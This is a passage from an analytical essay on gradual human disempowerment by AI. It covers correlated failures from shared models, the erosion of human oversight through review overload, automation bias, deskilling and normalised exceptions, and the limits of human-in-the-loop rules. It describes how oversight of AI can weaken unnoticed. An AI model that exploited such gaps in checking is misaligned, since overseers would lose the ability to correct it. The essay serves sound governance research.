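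He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has regulated AI lightly. AI is likely to spread at different speeds in each, with different political results. The expectation of very powerful AI could provoke an upheaval before the technology exists. This upheaval, the "social singularity" of his title, might accelerate, redirect or stop AI development.

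His critique is fairer to one of its targets than to the other. Kasirzadeh mentions local recoveries, and her diagram shows them as zigzags in the line for accumulating risk. She also writes of a point beyond which negative feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process", so she assumes that it contained the process until then. But her storm scenario includes no successful resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist, but they expect companies and countries that hold back to lose out to their rivals, and they give little attention to organised political conflict. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* made the related complaint that the argument needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

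Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI weakens this kind of leverage, so the same strike might achieve less ten years later. Mobilisation is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the protesters, but the harm is smaller then and fewer people have a reason to protest. This is one reason researchers want indicators of human influence.

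Jedlička does not predict a good outcome. He writes that if a government suppresses an uprising, the existing order may become stronger. He also thinks the gradual path could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. Past societies escaped their technological traps, but this offers little reassurance because the accounts come from societies that survived.

In a single-author workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) offers one reason why correction might fail. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, structural risks. Sahoo imagines a future in which AI systems decide what information officials see, and favour whatever provokes the strongest reaction. Governments then move money and staff from prevention to emergencies. Analysts who could have spotted the slow risks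 leave, and officials hand more decisions to AI because fewer people are left who can make them. With less human expertise, governments rely even more on AI to identify what is urgent. Over time, they also lose the ability to revise the values that developers built into the systems years earlier.

Sahoo turns part of this into an equation. If C is the capacity of human institutions to challenge AI recommendations, then each year

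C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

where D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If officials delegate everything and never use their own judgement, capacity falls by 17% a year, and about 16% of it is left after ten years.

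In this equation, capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise, which rules out officials retraining, ministries rehiring experts or scandals leading to reform. The decline is therefore an assumption of the model, and Jedlička's complaint about one-way feedback applies to the model more clearly than to either of the papers he criticises. Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after about 15 to 20 years, and that standard safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions, delay this point but don't prevent it. With safeguards, the paper puts the point at 25 to 35 years in the text but at 25 years, plus or minus four, in a chart. Sahoo took the rates from studies of skill loss in organisations and individuals, so nobody should read these estimates as forecasts for a government.

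### Acts that a prohibition could name

A prohibition applies only when someone does what it forbids. In the tax loop, the first act it could forbid is a firm replacing a worker with AI. A law could describe this act precisely, but a general ban would also stop a dentist from automating her appointment reminders. Nobody performs the next two changes, the shift in tax revenue and the decline in the government's need for its citizens, because they result from many people's combined choices.

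Near the end of this process, there may again be specific acts that a rule could prohibit. A government that no longer needs its citizens might cancel an election or use automated police to crush a protest. A treaty could forbid both, but by then the people who would have to enforce it at home might have lost much of their power. The government might also never do anything so obvious, since elections that change little don't threaten it.

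The most promising acts to prohibit are decisions to give AI formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in particular fields, and restricting AI ownership of assets. Sahoo would reserve some high-impact decisions for human deliberation, even when this is slower, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop practising it. At least in principle, a lawyer could write such rules and an inspector could detect breaches.

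In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument to armed forces. A general has good reason to choose a faster and cheaper AI system over a human operator, and may seem irresponsible if he doesn't. Each replacement makes operations harder for the remaining people to follow. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states might insist that their adversaries keep human control of their weapons, because a state that distrusts the other side's officers would trust a fully autonomous arsenal even less. They cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

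A rule that only a person may authorise a nuclear launch, which resembles the Global Call's example of a red line on nuclear command, is clearly broken if an AI authorises one. A commander who keeps the authority but has come to approve whatever the AI recommends would not break it. Fujimoto and Benz warn that such losses of control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority.

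Prohibitions cover more of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Its trigger is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and both the Global Call's examples and the Beijing statement include serious cyberattacks. The Global Call also lists mass surveillance and mass persuasion, two of the harms that weaken society before the attack. If states enforced these prohibitions, they might prevent the attack and some of the earlier damage. Mass unemployment and extreme inequality would remain, and a society weakened by them could collapse after some other shock.

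The tax loop is harder to interrupt in this way. A ban on AI systems owning assets, for example, would not affect it, because people own all the companies involved.

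## Correlated failures from shared AI systems

The tax loop causes harm over years, but permitted decisions can also add up to harm in a single day if the institutions making them all rely on the same AI system. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

### Why testing each system misses the risk

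Suppose that 100 institutions, instead of the ten hospitals in the earlier example, each use an AI tool that fails on one day in a hundred. On average, one tool fails per day whether the tools fail independently or share a single fault, but a shared fault makes all 100 fail on the same day.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | about 37% | 99% |
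| Chance that two particular institutions fail on the same day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that 20 or more fail together | below 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1% |

As with the hospitals, an inspector who tests each tool separately can't tell the two cases apart, even if she visits all 100 institutions, each on a different day. She has to watch at least two institutions on the same days and count how often they fail together. Experience can also mislead her, because the sector with the shared fault has no failures on 99 days out of 100 and so looks safer.

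Most real systems share some of their faults. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this case. If N systems make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two systems' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding systems shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Averaging 100 systems with a correlation of only 0.1 is about as reliable as averaging nine independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, averaging 30 models' answers is as reliable as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

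### A better tool can lead to worse hiring

A shared tool can do harm even if it never breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model in which two firms hire from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in a random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

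In an example with invented numbers, Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cal nothing. A sound evaluation ranks them in that order, while a mistaken one puts Ana last. Each firm's own evaluator makes this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm makes it only 8% of the time, but if both firms use the algorithm, they make the mistake together.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
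|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 5.80 | 5.80 | 11.60 |
| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.40 | 5.44 | 11.84 |
| Both use the algorithm | 5.60 | 5.60 | 11.20 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off than before. Ana goes unhired only if both firms overlook her, which happens 4% of the time with separate evaluators (0.2 × 0.2) and 8% of the time with the shared algorithm.

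Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. A firm that picks second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though doing so lowers their combined payoff. Not every more accurate algorithm has this effect. If the tool in the example were wrong only 3% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it.

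### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Institutions often buy different tools that share training data or an underlying model. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether such tools tend to fail the same people. Their score divides the share of people whom every tool fails by the share expected if the tools failed independently. If two tools each fail 10% of people, and their failures are independent, about 1% of people should be failed by both. If the observed share is 3%, the score is 3.

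Sharing training data reliably raised the score on three datasets used in fairness research. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how they adapted it. These experiments used models older than ChatGPT, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a far larger comparison, of more than 350 language models. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs from 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by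 chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture or of similar size. Accurate models also shared more of their remaining mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A hospital that buys the best model from a second supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, while random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the firms were all filling the same job and would have rejected some of the same weak applicants using any competent ranking.

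More recent tests have also found shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with about 90% for the best single model. On 98% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often went against it.

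Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than the pairwise correlations would predict. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 22 such questions.

Variety still offers some protection. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI tools wrote 48 programs to the same specification. All 48 passed the same 200 tests and were then run on a million more inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their faults had been independent. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Human programmers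 had also made overlapping mistakes on this task in a 1986 experiment.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones correctly, and their mistakes on any given question are independent. Each model is wrong on 40% of the test, so multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 16% of questions. Both will actually be wrong on about 28%.

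Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the sources of Kim and colleagues' question data with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, these seemed uncorrelated, because a question they all missed looked hard. Once they added other companies' models, some of which could answer such questions, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. This method can therefore miss blind spots shared by every model it includes. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right for that dataset, and they prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

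*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) partly tests whether shared errors can be explained by the difficulty of the questions. It covers AI models that judge which of two answers is better, and it measures difficulty with a separate group of openly available models. On one test, the errors of leading judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, and adjusting for difficulty barely changed it. This suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation, at least for these judges.

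The choice of baseline matters more for the remedy than for the immediate harm. If every hospital's tool misreads the same rare kind of scan, patients everywhere get the wrong diagnosis, whether the tools share a blind spot or the scan is hard to read. But a different model might correct a shared blind spot, while it won't help with a scan that no model can read.

### Do AI errors spread to people?

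Shared errors would do more damage if people adopted them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this among people who forecast public events on the website Metaculus. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

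Some of that correlation is unavoidable. Spiro measures error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors on every toss. The 0.77 figure therefore reflects both shared bias and uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

Spiro tested whether people had picked up the models' errors by examining 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro detected no influence from AI.

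This is weak evidence that errors don't spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. All three models were also less accurate than the Metaculus forecasters, who therefore had little reason to copy them. A student or a busy official might rely on a chatbot much more.

### The case for monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that many objections to shared algorithms fail. Raghavan also helped prove the hiring theorem.

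Hedden and Raghavan respond to the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They argue that the number of jobs stays the same, so sharing an algorithm may change who is unemployed without changing how many people are. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate misses out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate's chance of missing out is one in three either way. This argument also limits what Kim and colleagues' simulation can show, because the simulation counted interviews, not jobs.

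Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent tools together provide more information than one tool of the same quality. But a developer could combine them into a better tool, and in their hiring simulations, firms that shared the combined tool chose the best candidates. They concede that this may be impractical, since someone would still have to build and maintain all the separate tools. They also cite a result that limits the damage when firms can choose their own ranking method, because the total quality they achieve is at least half the best possible.

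They regard the loss of exploration as perhaps the strongest objection. If a shared tool underrates an unfamiliar candidate after a few unlucky results, perhaps nobody will try that person again, whereas separate tools give the candidate several chances. Many online platforms reduce this problem by testing options that currently look worse.

The reply about jobs works only if the number of places is fixed. When one applicant is turned down, another gets the job, but when a tool misses a tumour, no other patient gains a diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. They mention the comparison with crop disease but do not analyse a fault that hits every user at once. Their combined tool would still be a single tool, so one bad update could stop it everywhere.

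### Errors, vulnerabilities and reactions

A shared error occurs when many tools give the same wrong answer. If ten banks use similar models and all refuse a creditworthy borrower, each refusal seems to confirm the others. The borrower's best chance of getting a loan is a loan officer who uses different information.

A shared vulnerability is a weakness that lets one fault or attack disable many systems. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks that had each made an ordinary decision to buy security software. This is an analogy from conventional software, since no AI model made a bad judgement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how AI could create shared vulnerabilities. If similar models write, defend and test a program, the tester may miss the same flaw as the writer,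 and the flaw then reaches every customer.

In a shared reaction, many systems respond in the same way to the same event. Each response may be reasonable alone, as when a trader sells a falling share, but the combined selling can cause a crash. Ross and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

Ross and colleagues also tested language models as traders in a simulated market with a single asset. When the models had accurate information, replacing random traders with them brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every model commentary falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only models traded, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Because the shared misinformation was built into the experiment,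 the results show how much damage it could do but not how often it would arise.

### What a rule would have to regulate

If 100 institutions share a tool and all fail on the same day, it is hard to say who broke a rule. Each buyer, from the first to the hundredth, chose an approved product with a 1% failure rate, and the supplier sold every customer a tool that met the standard. The Global Call's list of example red lines forbids none of this. Ross and colleagues add that each institution has a reason to use the most capable model available, even if the sector would be safer with more variety.

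A rule could limit any one supplier's market share. Hedden and Raghavan quote critics who would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a sector. Such a limit would be easy to check, but it could miss tools that several companies build on the same model and sell under different names.

A diversity rule would have to consider how tools behave as well as who sells them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to measure how similarly models behave by compressing pairs of models' answers together, since similar texts take up less space when combined. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. The relationship was too weak for a regulator to use the measure to certify that any particular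 pair was independent.

Diversity may also require some institutions to use a worse tool. Suppose the 100 institutions replace their shared tool, which fails 1% of the time, with ten independent tools. Each new tool serves ten institutions and fails 2% of the time. The expected number of institutions that fail doubles to two a day. The chance that at least half fail together falls from 1% to less than one in a million, but the chance that 20 or more fail rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The regulator has to decide how large a joint failure the sector can survive before she can tell which arrangement is safer.

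Fallback capacity is easier to require of each institution separately. A regulator could order every hospital to show once a year that it can treat patients for two days without its AI tools, and a hospital that failed the drill would be in breach. The regulator would still have to check that the hospitals weren't all counting on the same backup supplier or the same temporary staff. The drill would prepare staff for an obvious outage. It would help much less if all the tools recommended the same plausible but wrong dose, because staff would have no obvious reason to stop using them.

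## Erosion of human oversight

Oversight erosion is a decline in people's ability to check and correct AI systems while their formal duty to do so remains. For example, a doctor may still sign for every dose an AI tool recommends but no longer examine it. If every hospital's tool recommended the same wrong dose, a doctor who checked each one could still catch the mistake, as long as she had time to look and knew enough to disagree.

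Four processes can cause this.

| Process | What drives it | Effect | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review load | AI output grows faster than reviewers' time | Reviewers spend less time on each item or skip some | More approvals without comment, longer queues |
| Automation bias | The system is usually right, and checking takes effort | Reviewers accept its mistakes | Reviewers miss errors that a tester planted |
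| Loss of skill | AI does work that people used to practise | People do worse without it and miss more of its mistakes | Worse results in unaided work |
| Drift of norms | Exceptions cause no immediate harm, and rivals are moving faster | Each exception becomes the baseline for judging the next | Repeated waivers, looser rules |

The processes can reinforce one another. A reviewer who is short of time has more reason to trust the system, and if she trusts it she gets less practice at finding its mistakes.

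### When output outgrows the reviewers

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports a year for a team that has 1,000 hours to review them, and its output then doubles every year. The team starts with an hour per report, but has only 30 minutes after one year, 15 after two and seven and a half after three. If a proper check takes half an hour, the team can still check every report properly after one year, because it started with time to spare. After three years, it can properly check only a quarter of them.

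Even if a manager hired enough people to increase reviewers' hours by half every year, they would have only about 25 minutes per report after three years. A tool that let them work twice as fast would offset only one year's growth in the number of reports.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes a similar problem in scientific peer review. One author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers also used to treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, but AI now lets authors produce it with little effort. Kostakos expects AI to eventually review papers as well as write them, though this is an opinion piece and he does not measure the trend.

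The best measurements come from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

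The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
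| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99, and the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers therefore did more visible checking in total but covered a smaller share of the work.

The company kept pace with the surge by having more changes bypass human review, and late in the period it began letting AI approve some of them automatically. Careful review did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

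Several results make the picture less alarming. The share of pull requests merged fell slightly (He and colleagues call it essentially flat), whereas it should have risen if reviewers had begun to approve everything. The share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. When people did review AI-authored changes, they wrote about 9% more comments than on comparable human-authored ones and took about 20% longer.

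As He and colleagues acknowledge, a lenient reviewer merges bad code too, so the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the standard of review has changed. The data also do not cover outages, security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. They are better evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline, and they come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

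### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. Deferring to the system is often sensible. If it is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 99 times in 100, and she saves time. But her employer hired her to catch the one case the system gets wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

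Training does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Half the physicians received sound recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, and the average was 73.3%.

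The Pakistani trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice, so some of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. The Pakistani trial also planted errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real tool, so it overstates the average loss, though a doctor might find a rare error harder to spot.

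The size of the effect varies widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI improved performance overall and that automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjustment for age, trust in AI and other differences.

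*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical practice that found no sign of the bias. Notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were not reliably distinguishable from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because doctors who ignored it would also have written ordinary notes.

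Better warnings may help people oversee AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in half the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The rating averaged scores from three other language models, so it may miss mistakes that models share. Asking the AI to explain itself is less promising, since explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers.

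### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to know how to do a task to disagree with an AI system about it. In Sahoo's model of declining institutions, people are assumed to lose this knowledge as they delegate. Some of the first direct tests of this assumption come from doctors who perform colonoscopies.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. This six-point fall is large for such a short period,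 but the study did not randomise patients, and a seasonal effect or a change in who came for examination could explain part of it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

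| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors provide a better comparison with Poland, and their results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely.

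Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

Even a temporary loss of skill would weaken oversight, because doctors need to catch the tool's mistakes while they are using it. Neither study covers doctors who train with AI from the start and may never learn to do the task without it.

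### When exceptions become the norm

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how norms drifted before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were meant to contain hot gas. After some earlier flights, engineers found that gas had damaged the seals, which the original design did not allow for. But those shuttles had returned safely, so engineers and managers came to accept a little damage as normal, and later rather more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, so she did not blame rule-breaking.

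Human oversight could erode gradually in a hospital that requires a second doctor to check every dose its AI recommends. One busy night a manager waives the check, and no patient is harmed. Soon the hospital waives it every night, and then at weekends too. The manager allows each new exception because it is not much worse than the previous month's practice.

Pressure from rivals gives an organisation another reason to relax its rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

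Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

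Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post announcing the new version. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

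Anthropic now publishes safety goals in place of the pledge and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It will try to follow stricter recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The case only partly fits Vaughan's account. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should now make one. If rivals reason this way, one company's exception becomes standard practice in the industry. But the change at NASA was so gradual that the people involved hardly saw it as a change, whereas Anthropic announced its decision and critics objected at once.

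In November 2026, Anthropic went against this drift by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates at the time. The pause shows that a company can still hold back without a pledge, but the old pledge, though also voluntary, told outsiders in advance what would make the company stop.

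### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Lawmakers often respond to worries about AI by requiring a human in the loop, a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. An inspector can easily check that a file has an approval, but the approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the file or a few seconds. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and the records cannot show how closely the reviewers read them.

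All four processes can occur without anyone breaking such a rule. The reviewer with seven and a half minutes per report can still sign every one. A doctor who trusts the AI completely, or who has forgotten how to do the work herself, can also keep signing. A manager can cut the time allowed for each check every year and still require a signature.

A rule that a person must approve every report can even make oversight worse. In the example of the 8,000 reports, the team has time to check a quarter of them properly or all of them hurriedly. Suppose a proper check catches 90% of errors. Properly checking a random quarter would then catch 22.5% of all errors, which is better than hurrying unless hurried checks catch more than that. The team would do better if it could tell which reports were riskiest and check those. The rule prevents the team from checking only some of the reports and pushes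 it towards checking all of them hurriedly.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, track the code that people no longer look at, and set targets for depth of review as well as for output. A company that does this admits that people do not check everything, which may be hard to defend after an accident.

### Measuring whether people really check

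A regulator could instead demand evidence that people are actually checking, though every such requirement imposes some burden. Most of these requirements rely on numbers that an inspector can verify in one workplace, so a bright-line rule can address this harm more easily than it can address the tax loop.

The employer could set a minimum time per decision. At half an hour each, 8,000 reports need 4,000 hours of review, four times what the team has. The employer must either hire more reviewers or leave three-quarters of the reports unused, and either way it loses much of the saving that led it to buy the AI. Reviewers could also open a file and wait out the minimum time without reading it. Extra time may not fix automation bias either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although the experiment may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

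A regulator could also monitor the override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers reject. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers reject 0.1% of its decisions, they catch at most one error in twenty. But the regulator needs to know the error rate to work this out, which means paying independent experts to recheck a sample of decisions. Otherwise, a low override rate might just mean that the AI is good. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse, because reviewers would reject sound decisions to meet it.

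Planting errors, as the researchers did in the medical trials, is a more direct test. If an inspector hid 50 mistakes among 5,000 files and reviewers found 30, she would know they missed about 40% of mistakes like those. The planted files would add only 1% to the workload. But someone would have to make sure no planted mistake reached a patient, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted mistakes without getting better at finding the AI's.

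Staffed fallback means keeping enough people who can do the work without AI and giving them regular practice. Unlike an annual drill, it also maintains the skill needed to spot a plausible wrong answer. The employer has to pay for staff it doesn't need on a normal day, and patients may also be worse off. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the whole difference came from the AI, these doctors would miss polyps in about eight more of every hundred patients on a day of unaided practice. Experienced doctors could work unaided with no measurable harm to patients, but beginners need the practice more.

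## Measuring harm that no single system causes

A regulator can plant errors in a hospital's files to measure how well the hospital checks its AI tools. When harm builds up across a whole country, she needs to measure the total, and a law can be based on that measure only if the measure meets five conditions. Fishing limits are a familiar example of a law based on a total.

1. The measure names a quantity, such as tonnes of cod landed in a year.
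2. It has a baseline for comparison, such as the catch in 1990.
3. Its unit adds up, so an official can combine the catches of forty boats.
4. The data come from a source that the boats' owners cannot easily manipulate. A harbour scale is better than a skipper's logbook.
5. At a stated level something has to happen, such as the closure of the fishery.

Human influence has no obvious unit. The share of decisions that AI makes is a natural substitute, but averaging shares across companies can mislead. Suppose AI makes 90 of the 100 decisions at one company and 990 of the 9,900 at another. The average of the two shares is 50%, yet AI makes only 1,080 of the 10,000 decisions, or about 11%. A regulator therefore needs the counts from every company and has to decide whether approving a mortgage should carry the same weight as answering an email.

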